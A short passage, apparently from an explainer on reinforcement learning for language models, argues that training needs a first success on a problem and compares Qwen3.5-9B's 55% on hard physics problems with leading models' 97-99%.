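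The need for a first success follows from the algorithm, so it should apply to models of any size. The percentages probably don't apply to larger models or longer runs. A larger base model may solve a problem once in a hundred attempts when a small one solves it once in a million, and a longer run draws more groups, so reinforcement learning would have far more successes to learn from. Developers can also supply worked examples or hints for problems the model never solves. On 46 of the physics problems where the usual method fails, Qwen3.5-9B scored 55% after reinforcement learning, while the leading models that Ran and colleagues tested scored between 97% and 99% with reasoning switched on. The test can't determine how much of that lead came from larger base models, examples or reinforcement learning.
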